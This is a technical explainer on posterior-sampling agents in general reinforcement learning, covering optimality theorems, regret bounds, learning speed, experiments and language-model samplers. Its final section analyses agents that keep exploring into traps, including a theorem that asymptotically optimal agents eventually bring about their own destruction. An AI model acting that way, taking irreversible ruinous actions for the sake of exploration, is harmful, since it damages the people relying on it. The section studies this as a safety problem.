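The second condition, *consistency*, requires every program in the *core* of the true program to eventually recommend the same actions as the true program. Ortega and Braun define the core as the programs that the agent cannot tell apart from the true one while it follows the true program's policy. The left-lever and right-lever programs of the previous section violate this condition, so the agent keeps switching between their policies.

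Ortega and Braun call their assumptions mild, but Leike and colleagues call them "arguably quite strong" and seem to be right, because both conditions fail in ordinary bandits. For the two levers that pay out with probability 0.75 and 0.25, the evidence from one pull has a standard deviation of 0.95 natural units. After 10,000 pulls, the total typically differs from its average by about 95, and this difference keeps growing with more pulls, so no fixed C is large enough. The agent still learns which lever is better, because the average total is about 5,500 after 10,000 pulls.

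The consistency condition fails if one program is too optimistic about a lever that the true policy never pulls. Suppose lever 1 pays out with probability 0.9 and lever 2 with probability 0.5, but a false program assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95. An agent that pulls only lever 1 can't tell the true program from the false one, though they recommend different levers. The failure does no harm here, because whenever the agent draws the false program, it pulls lever 2 and collects evidence against that program. The condition is needed only where both policies avoid every action that could distinguish the programs.

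The rule also did well in simulations that the theorem doesn't cover. Ortega and Braun ran it 1,000 times on bandits with ten levers, for 1,000 steps each time. It earned less at first than Gittins indices, a method that computes the optimal discounted strategy in advance, but did as well by the end. A rule that mixed in random pulls stalled at choosing the best lever about 60 per cent of the time. In a small maze with one-way passages, the Bayesian control rule reached an average reward of 0.358 per step, compared with 0.306 for the best of three versions of a standard learning method.

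### The 2016 theorem

Leike and colleagues replaced both conditions with a rule for when to draw again. Their agent keeps each draw for one effective horizon, which covers all but a fraction εₜ of the remaining discount weight, and εₜ shrinks towards zero. They proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment in its class. The class can be infinite, as long as the programs can be listed and the true one has some prior weight. The environment may be random, depend on the whole history and contain traps.

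The proof has four steps.

1. **The posterior settles.** According to the mixture, a program's expected weight after the next observation equals its present weight. Weights with this property converge on almost every run, and the true program's weight doesn't converge to zero. The chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100, whatever the agent does. From some step on, a finite set of programs therefore holds nearly all the weight, and each program in the set always keeps at least some minimum weight w.
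2. **Predictions agree along the agent's own path.** David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a mixture's predictions of the whole future converge to the truth if the truth has some weight in the mixture. Here the "whole future" is what will happen under the policy that the agent is actually following. Late in the run, the true program and a newly drawn one almost certainly give nearly the same probabilities to the agent's possible futures.
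3. **The agent keeps trying every program that has lasting weight.** Let ν be one of these programs. With probability at least w², the agent draws ν twice in a row, and two draws cover a full effective horizon from any step within the first. Suppose the true program and the drawn one differed by d about the results of ν's best policy. They would then differ by at least w² · d about the agent's own future. Step 2 makes that difference as small as we like, so d must become small too.
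4. **The drawn program's best policy is nearly best in truth.** Write μ for the true program, ρ for the drawn one and β for a small number. Once d is below 2β, and the rewards beyond the horizon are worth at most β, the two programs agree to within 3β about the value of each other's best policy. Then

   value of μ's best policy in μ
   ≤ its value in ρ + 3β
   ≤ value of ρ's best policy in ρ + 3β
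   ≤ value of ρ's best policy in μ + 6β.

The agent is following ρ's best policy, so its gap is at most about 6β. We can make the probability that any of these steps fails as small as we like by waiting long enough.

The argument fails for AIXI at step 3. AIXI's predictions also become accurate along its own path, but it may never follow the policies that other programs recommend. For step 3 to work, the sampler's predictions have to become very accurate. If w is 0.01, a difference of 0.05 in predictions about the results of ν's policy may correspond to a difference of only 0.000005 in predictions about the agent's own future.

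The agent doesn't have to identify the true program. Leike and colleagues explain that the posterior comes to favour programs that are indistinguishable from the true one along the agent's path. The sampler also deliberately tries only policies that are optimal for some program it might draw, so it can remain ignorant of large parts of its environment and still act well.

### From value to total reward

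Value is discounted and counts only what is still achievable. Regret counts all the reward that the agent has lost since the beginning, without discounting. To derive a result about regret, Leike and colleagues need an assumption about mistakes. Suppose one agent follows the best policy for t − 1 steps and another follows any policy at all, however bad. Both then switch to the best policy. The environment is *recoverable* if the difference in their expected values at step t tends to zero even for the worst choice of bad policy:

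supπ | E*[V*(h)] − Eπ[V*(h)] | → 0.

Here V*(h) is the best value achievable after the history h of the first t − 1 steps. E* averages over the histories that the best policy produces, and Eπ over those that policy π produces.

The loss from a mistake must therefore shrink over time, which depends partly on the discounting. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step, another gives 0, and changing rooms takes one step with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, being in the wrong room always loses the agent 0.1 of the discounted reward still available, so this environment isn't recoverable, even though the agent can always change rooms. If step t instead has weight e^(−√t)/√t, one lost step loses about 0.005 of that reward at step 10,000 and 0.0005 at step 1,000,000. Under a discount function like this, whose horizon keeps growing, an environment with finitely many states is recoverable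 if the agent can always get from any state that matters in the long run to any other.

The regret theorem also requires the discount weights to be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age. Under these conditions, any policy that is optimal in mean has *sublinear regret* in a recoverable environment, which means that its regret after m steps, divided by m, tends to zero. The agent's average reward therefore catches up with that of the best policy.

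All of these conditions matter. An agent whose horizon grows in proportion to its age might keep spending a fixed share of its life exploring. Without recoverability, regret can grow in proportion to time even for an agent that knows the environment and maximises discounted reward. Suppose an agent can choose between 0.54 per step for ever and a reward of 1 now followed by 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second option is worth the same as 0.55 per step, so the agent takes it and then loses 0.04 on every later step.

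Neither theorem says how long any of this takes. The main inequality in the regret proof bounds the loss over m steps by

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the effective horizon at step m, and t₀ is a step after which the agent's discounted shortfall from the best policy stays below ε. Dividing by m leaves only ε in the limit, because t₀ is fixed and H grows more slowly than m. But the proof doesn't provide a value for t₀. It gets t₀ from the convergence of the posterior and of the predictions, and the theorems behind these set no time limit. No single t₀ could work for every environment in a large class, because an environment may follow one rule for a billion steps and then change. Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible in this generality.

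### A gap that keeps coming back

Leike and colleagues also show that their agent is not strongly optimal. In their example, the agent can stay at home and receive 1/2 per step, or leave on a detour. The first step of the detour gives 0. The agent can then turn back, receiving another 0 as it returns home, or go on, in which case it receives 0 twice before it is home again. In the true environment, going on never leads to a place with a higher reward, but for every number k there is a program in which it does from step k onwards.

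Until the agent tests program k, it observes only what program k predicted, so the program keeps at least its starting weight. The agent therefore eventually draws it, unless another test has already refuted it. A completed detour at step t refutes every program with k up to t but none of the later ones. With probability 1, the agent starts infinitely many such detours.

Consider the agent after the first step of a detour. The best policy turns back, and its value is

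(1 − γ) · (0 + γ/2 + γ²/2 + …) = γ/2.

The agent, however, sticks to its sample and goes on, which delays its return by a step. Its value is at most γ²/2, while the optimal value is γ/2, so the gap is at least (γ − γ²)/2. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 0.45 and the agent's is at most 0.405, so the gap is at least 0.045. A gap of this size recurs forever, so the agent isn't strongly optimal.

This doesn't contradict optimality in mean, because the detours become extremely rare. Suppose the true program starts with half the weight, and programs 1, 2, 3 and so on start with 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. After a detour at step 20, the untested programs have a combined weight of about one millionth.

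The gap arises because the agent commits to a draw. If it drew again after the first step of the detour, it would almost certainly draw the true program and turn back. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing again at every step, as the Bayesian control rule does, could give strong optimality under strong assumptions about the discount function. They don't prove this, and Leike repeats it as an expectation in his thesis later that year.

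The third step of the proof suggests why the discounting would matter. To follow one program through a horizon of 44 steps, an agent that draws a new program at every step would need to draw the same one 44 times in a row, so w² would become w⁴⁴. This number is tiny but positive. If the horizon kept growing, it would tend to zero and the argument would fail.

### Inq: exploring one step at a time

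*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that a policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, which was still an open question in 2016. Its agent, Inq (short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner"), follows AIXI's policy most of the time and sometimes takes a step of an *expedition*, a plan for the next m steps that maximises the information it expects to gain. Inq explores through these steps instead of by sampling programs. It measures information gain by the relative entropy between its posterior at the end of the expedition and the one at the start.

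At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length m, including those that it could have started up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G },

where G is the information that Inq expected the expedition to bring when it began, and η is a constant that the designer chooses. The first term keeps the total probability of exploring from exceeding 1. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue, so it completes a two-step expedition with probability at most 1/144 and a three-step one with probability at most about 1 in 47,000. This looks wasteful, but it avoids the flaw in the sampling agent. If Inq committed itself to long expeditions, Cohen and colleagues explain, its value would drop sharply again and again.

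The proof works because Inq can expect to gain only a finite amount of information in total. The prior weights fall slightly faster than 2⁻ˡ with program length l, which gives the prior finite entropy and so limits the expected gain. If the probability of some m-step expedition didn't tend to zero, Inq would keep completing expeditions of that length and gaining substantial information from them, which would exceed this limit. Since this probability depends on the expected gain from an expedition, that gain tends to zero as well. Once Inq expects to learn almost nothing from even the most informative m-step plan, it can predict the result of every m-step plan, including the best one. By then it hardly explores, so its value is close to the best possible.

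This argument requires a bounded effective horizon, as under geometric discounting, so that one fixed m is long enough. With a growing horizon, the lookahead Inq needs might grow faster than Inq can learn. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal in this class.

Inq learns more than the sampler because it also tries plans it expects to be informative, even if no program recommends them. Leike and colleagues describe the sampler's exploration as more reward-oriented than that of BayesExp, an earlier agent that also explores to gain information. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

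Cohen and colleagues compared approximations of the three agents on grids in which one cell gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The agents performed about equally well on a 10 by 10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp did better than the sampler on a 20 by 20 grid. All three planned only six steps ahead, although with the test's discount factor of 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight. If the sampler drew a program that placed the reward more than six steps away, it moved at random, whereas the sampler in the theorem would have walked to the reward. The result therefore shows a problem with combining sampling and short planning rather than a weakness of the sampling rule itself.

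In 2026, Kim and Lee required only that the gap eventually stay below some small ε. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random with a small fixed probability. Because of these random actions, the gap needn't tend to zero, but the designer can make the final gap as small as desired. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include a correct description of the rewards that its own behaviour brings.

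### Is the sampler weakly optimal?

Leike and colleagues (2016) left open whether their agent is also weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues mistakenly write that the 2016 paper proved this. Catt's 2022 thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, includes the Inq paper as a chapter. The thesis abstract correctly describes the sampler as optimal in mean, but the chapter still calls it weakly optimal. No proof of weak optimality seems to have appeared since.

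If the expected gap tends to zero, so does the expected average gap over the first n steps. The chance that this average exceeds any given positive size then also tends to zero. The remaining open question is whether the average tends to zero on almost every run or keeps returning to a noticeable size at ever rarer times.

For very far-sighted agents, the average gap can keep returning. With the discount weights 1/(t(t + 1)) and fractions εₜ that start at a tenth and shrink towards zero, a draw at step 1,000 lasts at least until step 10,000. By its end, it has taken up at least nine tenths of the agent's steps so far. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, where a test means going down from step t to step 2t, each test brings the average gap back to at least 0.03. If for every k the agent's class contains a program in which such a test succeeds from step k onwards, there is always another program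 left to test. The sampler is then not weakly optimal, although it is still optimal in mean by the 2016 theorem.

Under geometric discounting, the sampler is probably weakly optimal. If the fraction εₜ doesn't shrink too quickly, each draw takes up a vanishing share of a long lifetime, so the average gap could stay large only if bad draws remained a fixed share of all draws. The 2016 proof shows that, at any late step, the chance of a bad draw is very probably small. A proof of weak optimality would have to show that this chance tends to zero on almost every run.

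## How long can the learning take?

The 2016 convergence theorem gives no upper bound on how long the sampler takes to learn. Part of any delay comes from the environment. Suppose a reward follows only one particular sequence of ten actions, with two choices at each step, and a wrong sequence reveals only that it is wrong. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences, so every agent needs about 512 attempts on average. Posterior sampling can also learn slowly in environments where another agent with the same prior learns quickly.

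### Ten identical actions

Ortega and Braun describe such a case in the paper that introduced the Bayesian control rule. The agent has two actions, A and B, and two programs, each with weight 1/2. Under one program, k A's in a row earn a reward of 1, and any B sends the agent back to the start. The other program swaps the two actions. Until the agent completes a row of k identical actions, it receives no reward under either program, so the weights stay at 1/2.

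Taking the same action k times in a row settles the question, because the run either brings the reward or refutes the program that predicted it. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore repeats one action and has the answer after k steps. The Bayesian control rule samples a program from the posterior again at every step, so in effect it chooses each action by tossing a fair coin. A fair coin takes 2ᵏ − 1 tosses on average to land the same way k times in a row, which is 1,023 steps for k = 10 and 1,048,575 for k = 20.

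Ortega and Braun suggest keeping each draw for several steps. If a draw lasts L steps, the agent needs only about k/L identical draws in a row. For k = 10, the averages are as follows.

| Steps per draw | Draws needed | Steps until the agent knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

With ten steps per draw, the sampler is as fast as the Bayes-optimal agent. If each draw lasts 100 steps, the agent still learns the answer after ten, but half the time it then follows a refuted program for another 90. It could avoid this by drawing again as soon as an observation refutes its program. When programs assign probabilities, however, evidence usually builds up gradually, with no single observation to trigger a new draw.

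### Why no fixed period is enough

In a second version of the task, to succeed at step t the agent must have just taken about 10√t identical actions in a row, so the required row grows with time. A Bayes-optimal agent repeats one action from the beginning and succeeds at step 100, because 10√100 = 100. An agent that starts later needs a longer row, about 1,050 actions if it starts at step 10,000. For an agent that redraws at every step, the chance of ever completing a row is below 1 in 10²⁸. Ortega and Braun note that the rule fails to converge in most runs of this task, which violates their boundedness condition.

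They add that keeping a draw for several steps can also fail here, but they don't work out how. Suppose each draw lasts ten steps. A row from the beginning takes ten identical draws, which have a probability of 1/512. If the second draw differs from the first, a row starting with the second draw takes 11 identical draws, and later rows take 12, 13 and so on. The probabilities shrink so fast that they add up to about 0.3 per cent. In the other 99.7 per cent of runs, the agent never finds out which action is right.

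A period of 100 steps would solve this version, since the first draw would last long enough. But any fixed period L fails on some task whose required row grows faster. Suppose the row required at step t is √(10 · L · t) steps long. A row that starts at the first step then takes 10L steps, or ten draws, and every later row takes as many draws as before, so the agent again fails in 99.7 per cent of runs.

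The period therefore has to grow. Leike and colleagues tie it to the effective horizon, and this task shows why that makes sense. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, a reward 1,050 steps away counts for only about 0.00003 of its size, so an agent that misses it loses almost no discounted reward. If step t instead has weight e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows with the agent's age. At step 10,000, the next 1,430 steps or so carry all but a thousandth of the remaining weight, so a draw that lasts for that horizon is long enough to complete the row.

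### The price of information

Longer draws worsen a different problem, the reward lost while exploring. In the bandit that Leike and colleagues use to show a weakness of their own agent, the maximiser stays with a safe arm that pays 1 − ε, while the sampler searches n other arms for the only one that pays 1. Over n steps, the maximiser loses εn and a sampler that redraws at every step loses about n/2. With n = 100 and ε = 0.001, the losses are 0.1 and 50, and the sampler needs about 50,000 more steps to make up the difference.

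An agent that kept each draw for 44 steps, the 99 per cent horizon for γ = 0.9, would do much worse. Unless it dropped refuted programs at once, it would pull each wrong arm 44 times and lose about 2,200 before it found the right one. The task that requires a row of identical actions calls for long draws and this bandit calls for short ones, but an agent in an unknown environment can't tell in advance which kind of task it faces.

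The sampler also ignores information that is easy to get. Suppose the bandit has a sign in place of the safe arm, and reading the sign gives no reward but shows the number of the best arm. An agent that reads it gives up one step's reward and avoids a search that gives up about 50. The sampler never reads the sign, because reading it isn't the recommended action under any program. Each program already specifies which arm is best, so an agent that believed the program would learn nothing from the sign.

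Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed *information-directed sampling* as an answer to this weakness. The agent considers every way of choosing its next action, including random mixtures of actions. For each one it calculates two numbers from its posterior. The first, Δ, is the reward it expects to lose at this step compared with the best action. The second, g, is the number of bits it expects to learn about which action is best. It then makes the choice with the smallest value of

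Δ² / g.

Reading the sign has Δ = 1 and g = log₂ 100 = 6.64, so its ratio is 0.15. Trying one of the 100 arms has Δ = 0.99 but g is only 0.081, because the arm is probably a wrong one, so its ratio is 12.1. The agent reads the sign first because that has the lower ratio.

In the original bandit, pulling the safe arm gives the agent no information, so it sometimes tries an untested arm instead. If it does this with a small probability q, Δ is roughly ε + q and g is 0.081q. The ratio is smallest when q is about equal to ε. With ε = 0.001, the agent tests an arm about once in 1,000 steps and expects to lose 0.002 per step until it finds the best one. The table compares the expected losses for n = 100.

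| Length of the task | Always the safe arm | Posterior sampling | Information-directed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 1,000 | 50 | 99 |

Information-directed sampling loses about twice as much as the better of the other two policies in each row, without being given the length of the task. Russo and Van Roy proved that if the ratio never exceeds Ψ, the expected regret over T steps is at most √(Ψ · H · T), where H is the agent's initial uncertainty, in bits, about which action is best.

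The rule has two drawbacks for a universal agent. Calculating g involves all the programs, whereas a sampler plans with only one. The basic rule also evaluates actions only one step ahead. In the row task, no single early action brings information, so g is 0 for both actions and the ratio can't guide the choice. An agent would have to compare whole plans by the information they bring, as Inq does with its expeditions.

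### Where a rate is possible

Much stronger guarantees exist for simpler environments. Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave a regret bound for Strens's method in Markov decision processes that run in episodes. Each episode lasts τ steps, after which the process starts again. The agent keeps one draw for the whole episode and updates only at the end. With S states, A actions and T steps in total, the expected regret is at most of the order of

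τ · S · √(A · T),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as many steps only double this figure, so the average loss per step tends to zero.

The argument behind the bound has four steps.

1. Given the history, the true process and the drawn one have the same probability distribution, because the agent draws each process with exactly the probability that it is the true one. On average, the best achievable value is therefore the same in both.
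2. The regret of an episode is the best value in the true process minus what the agent's policy earns there. By step 1, the best value in the drawn process can replace the best value in the true one. The agent's policy is optimal for the drawn process, so the expected regret is the difference between what this one policy earns in the two processes.
3. That difference depends only on errors about the states and actions the agent actually meets. After n visits to a state and action, the estimated probabilities of the next state are off by about √(S/n), and an error can cost up to τ in lost reward.
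4. The sum of 1/√n over N visits is about 2√N. There are S · A pairs of states and actions, so the total over T steps is at most about 2√(S · A · T). Multiplying by τ√S gives the bound.

The result depends on each of these assumptions. The restart prevents a bad episode from ruining later ones. With finitely many observable states, the agent meets the same situations again and learns from each visit. Step 1 requires a correct prior, although Osband, Russo and Van Roy present the result as holding for any prior. The expectation is an average over environments drawn from the prior, so an agent whose prior excludes the real environment gets no guarantee.

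When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over T steps can't exceed T, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. If we ignore the constants, this happens after τ²S²A steps. For six states, two actions and episodes of 20 steps, that is 28,800 steps. After 2.88 million steps, the bound is a tenth of the maximum possible regret.

One could try to apply the result to general environments by treating every history within an episode as a separate state. With two actions, two possible observations and episodes of ten steps, there are about 350,000 such histories, and the bound becomes informative only after about 24 trillion steps. Without restarts, no history occurs twice, so the agent never revisits a state and the argument fails.

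Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) removes both the episodes and the averaging over a prior. It gives a near-optimal worst-case bound for an algorithm inspired by posterior sampling, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other. Leike and colleagues cite a result for an agent that has a list of ways to summarise its history into states and knows only that one of them works. Such an agent can keep its regret after T steps to the order of T^(2/3), which is about 10,000 after a million steps, compared with 1,000 for √T.

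Even in simple cases, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows much more slowly than the square root of the number of time steps, T. Leike and colleagues report that the worst-case regret is at least of the order of √(K · T) for bandits with K arms. For Markov decision processes with S states and A actions, it is at least of the order of √(D · S · A · T), where D is the number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect.

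### Early tests

Sampling saved computation in Ortega and Braun's test with ten-lever bandits, where the Bayesian control rule eventually matched Gittins indices. They ran the test 1,000 times for 1,000 steps each, drawing each lever's payout probability uniformly at random for every run. Computing the indices up to a horizon of 1,300 with a discount factor of 0.999 took several hours, whereas the sampler needed no preparation.

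The third agent in that test, which pulled the best lever only about 60 per cent of the time, was a weak baseline. Ortega and Braun say its probability of a random pull decayed from 0.1 with a factor of 0.99. If that factor applied at every step, the agent made only about ten random pulls in a whole run, an average of one per lever.

They argue that planned information gathering improves only the early phase, because every agent needs the same amount of data before its estimates settle. That fits the bandit, where the agent learns something about a lever each time it pulls it, but not their own row task, where the early phase takes ten steps for one agent and about 1,000 for the other.

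Their small maze, a seven-by-seven grid with one-way passages, tested whether the agent would settle for a mediocre loop. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.5 and moved the agent to a random square. Crossing a one-way passage earned a reward of 1, and the agent could cross the same passages repeatedly without looking for the goal. One move in ten went in a random direction. The comparison method was R-learning, which learns by trial and error to maximise average reward and uses a constant C to control how much it explores.

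| Agent | Average reward at the end (10 runs) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian control rule | 0.3582 |
| R-learning, C = 5 | 0.2049 |
| R-learning, C = 30 | 0.3056 |
| R-learning, C = 200 | 0.2314 |

R-learning with C = 5 or C = 30 earned more reward than the sampler at first. The sampler overtook it only after about 125,000 steps, in a world of fewer than 50 squares. Ortega and Braun attribute the slow start to the flat initial posterior, which made the sampler's early behaviour almost random.

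Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes*, reported two more tests of the same agent. They ran it once for a million steps in a ten-by-ten maze. After about 300,000 steps, the average reward suddenly began to rise faster, presumably because the agent had been following one of two mediocre loops and then found the best one.

They also generated 60 random decision processes with five actions each and ran the agents for 60,000 steps. With ten states, the sampler's average reward was 0.6998, compared with 0.6061 for R-learning and 0.7114 for an agent that knew the process. With 20 states, the averages were 0.6743, 0.5677 and 0.6906. The sampler earned about 98 per cent of the informed agent's reward both times. These processes were easy to explore because every action could lead to every state.

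In all these experiments on decision processes, the agent drew again at every step, but its draws were not independent. To save computation, it made each new draw by updating the previous draw one number at a time, in a single pass. A new draw could therefore resemble the last one, which may have given the agent some of the persistence that the pure rule lacks.

### AIXI and the sampler in the same maze

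*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared approximations of AIXI and several of its variants in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. One tile held a hidden dispenser, which gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was on that tile. The agent received a penalty of 1 for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The agents knew the map but not the dispenser's location, so they had one program per tile, all with equal weight. Both the AIXI agent and the sampler planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures before each action. The sampler kept each sampled program for six steps, the length of its planning horizon.

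The sampler did clearly worse over 50 runs, and its results varied widely. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the thesis behind the paper, reports that none of the 50 sampler runs found the dispenser before step 50. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons.

The sampler wastes time on each hypothesis because it walks to the tile where the drawn program places the dispenser and waits there until the next draw. Four steps without a payout are enough to rule out the tile with more than 99 per cent confidence (0.25⁴ is about 0.004). The AIXI agent keeps moving because its mixture shifts weight to the tiles it hasn't visited.

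A short planning horizon makes things worse, as it did in Cohen and colleagues' later comparison with Inq. The agent does nothing useful while the program it has sampled places the dispenser more than six steps away.

As Aslanides points out, the two faults need opposite fixes. Keeping each draw for less time would reduce the waiting, but reaching distant tiles takes longer plans, and the programs used one number for both. With separate numbers, the agent could plan far ahead but draw again sooner. Even then, it would visit the tiles in random order. Two random tiles on an open ten-by-ten grid are 6.6 steps apart on average, while an agent that searches systematically can usually move to a neighbouring tile.

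The comparison also depended on how the experimenters measured computation, because each of the sampler's simulations uses less of it. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and planned ten steps ahead.

In the thesis, the sampler easily beat Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of action values. The Q-learner chose 5 per cent of its actions at random, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. But it had no map and could sense only which neighbouring tiles were walls, so it could not tell many places apart. So the experiment compares an agent with a good model to one without, as much as it compares two ways of exploring.

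In the same thesis, two agents that sought improbable observations and ignored reward collected more reward than the AIXI agent, which casts some doubt on the benchmark. Aslanides had expected AIXI to be an upper limit for agents with the same programs and prior. Aslanides considered a fault in the planner but found no explanation. The cause of the sampler's poor performance is clear, but the exact size of its disadvantage is less certain.

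### Language models as parts of a sampler

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, built a posterior sampler out of language models. The agent's "posterior" is a written summary of its knowledge of the task and its uncertainty. At the start of each episode, one model reads the summary and writes one plausible hypothesis. A second model chooses the actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true. After the episode, a third model revises the summary. None of the three models is told to explore, so any exploration comes from the sampling.

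Arumugam and Griffiths first tried a bandit with five arms, one paying out with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.4. Their agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, had less regret over 100 pulls than ordinary Thompson sampling, but only when they raised the sampling model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 1.2. At 1 or below, the supposedly random draws tended to favour whichever arm had paid out most often, so the agent often behaved like a greedy one. They expect its regret to keep growing in proportion to time in a longer test. They ran the agent only 20 times and don't claim that it is better than ordinary Thompson sampling.

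In a customer-service task, the sampler's prior could leave out the truth. The agent had 20 turns to ask questions or suggest solutions, while two other models played the customer and the judge. When GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes, it sometimes missed the right one, and the sampler then had no way to find it. Even so, no rival agent was significantly better. When the experimenters made sure that the list included the true solution, without marking it, the sampler did far better than the rivals. But guaranteeing that the answer was on the list was also a hint, because it narrowed an open-ended search.

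The hardest test of planning was RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem. The agent can drift downstream for a reward of 0.005 or try to swim upstream for a reward of 1 at the far end. Each attempt to swim upstream succeeds with probability 0.35. Arumugam and Griffiths shortened the river to three states and gave the agent six steps per episode. The sampler failed with GPT-4o because the model couldn't keep track of the statistics for every state and action. With o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, the sampler's regret over 40 runs was similar to that of ordinary posterior sampling.

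The same change of model didn't help the competing agents. Reflexion, an agent that writes itself advice after each episode, stopped trying for the upstream reward after early failures. Another agent, which learns from past episodes placed in its prompt, found the best policy in just over a quarter of its runs and settled on the small reward in 60 per cent. On a longer river, however, the sampler's planning failed again even with the better model.

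The last two tasks had no randomness and gave feedback on every guess, so they mainly tested exploration. In one, the agent had eight attempts to find a code of three different digits, out of 720 possibilities. In the other, a version of Wordle, it had six attempts to find a five-letter word. The feedback showed whether each digit or letter was in the right place, in the wrong place or absent. The sampler had the lowest regret of the language-model agents in both tasks. In Wordle, the best rival did not significantly outperform the sampler even when the rival used DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model than the sampler's GPT-4o.

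These tasks suit posterior sampling well. Each episode ends in a restart, which determines how long to keep a draw. Guessing a code that fits all the feedback so far is usually informative, and the guess may be correct. The tests also used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may not have the same failures in bookkeeping and planning.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) recommends posterior sampling as a template for language agents, but its evidence for exploration in Wordle comes from the 2025 experiment. Arumugam and Griffiths also report preliminary work on a language-model version of information-directed sampling, which could choose a guess for the information it would provide, even when that guess can't be the answer.

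## What does sampling do where mistakes cannot be undone?

A *trap* is a state from which an agent can never again reach high reward. Following the drawn program keeps the sampler from settling too early, but it is dangerous if that program leads into a trap.

### A lever with one pull

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step. Once the agent pulls a lever, whatever it does afterwards, the reward is 1 at every step under one program, which has a weight of 0.1, and 0 at every step under another, which has a weight of 0.9.

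The maximiser compares 0.9 with 0.1 and never pulls. The sampler pulls as soon as it draws the optimistic program, which happens with probability 0.1 at each draw. Taking the safe action doesn't change the weights, because both programs predict the same reward for it. The chance that the sampler hasn't pulled after 20 draws is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the chance that it has ruined itself by then is 0.79.

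Holding each draw for longer only delays the pull. With γ = 0.99 and draws held for 459 steps, 20 draws take 9,180 steps. The sampler's expected value at the start is then 0.82, close to the maximiser's 0.9, compared with 0.17 if it redraws at every step. Either way, it eventually pulls with probability 1, and its expected reward per step falls to 0.1.

This isn't a failure under asymptotic optimality, because after a bad pull every action is equally good and the gap is zero. But the maximiser fails the test if the lever is good, because its gap then stays at 0.1 forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object to the standard because an agent can meet it after ending up in a disaster. Regret includes the loss, but the regret theorem for the sampler assumes a recoverable environment, which rules out traps like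 this one.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

The problem extends beyond the lever. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, anything it could repeatedly bring about will either happen or stop being possible. An agent that could repeatedly bring about its own destruction therefore ends up destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

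The theorem needs two conditions. The first, *no heaven*, is that the value the agent can get in the true environment doesn't approach 1, the maximum. The second is that the event is *accessible infinitely often*, meaning that some situation a computer could recognise keeps recurring, and a fixed computable plan of k steps from there causes the event with probability at least ε each time.

The proof has four steps.

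1. Suppose the agent carries out the plan only n times and then never again.
2. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the plan has been carried out n + 1 times, and from then on gives a reward of 1 forever. A computer can simulate it, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal there too.
3. The agent sees the same history in both environments. For a one-step plan, it is therefore always one action away from a value of 1 in the second environment whenever the situation recurs, while its own value stays lower. The gap keeps coming back, which contradicts strong optimality. For a longer plan, the same argument applied to the first k − 1 steps shows that the agent completes those infinitely often, so it is infinitely often one action short of the end.
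4. The agent therefore carries out the plan infinitely often. The chance of avoiding the event through N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which tends to zero. With ε = 0.01, it is below 1 per cent after 500 attempts.

A second theorem covers weakly optimal agents. If the situation recurs in a positive share of all steps, either the event happens or it stops being accessible that often.

The first theorem applies to Inq, which is strongly optimal under geometric discounting, and the second applies to BayesExp. Neither applies to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues say that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring seems reasonable in view of their result. The second theorem applies to the sampler only if the sampler is weakly optimal, which is an open question, but Cohen and colleagues state that all three exploring agents try everything even where heaven exists.

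If a lever is always available and ordinary rewards stay below, say, 0.9, the sampler will eventually pull it. Consider a twin of the true program that differs only in predicting a reward of 1 forever after the pull. The two programs make the same predictions until then, so the twin keeps a lasting weight and every new draw has at least some fixed chance of selecting it. When it is selected, the agent pulls the lever. This may take a long time. If the twin needs 20 extra bits and the true program has nearly all the weight, the twin is selected about once in a million draws, or once in 480 million steps if each draw lasts 459 steps. But an environment with many untested actions has many such twins, so one of them may be selected much sooner.

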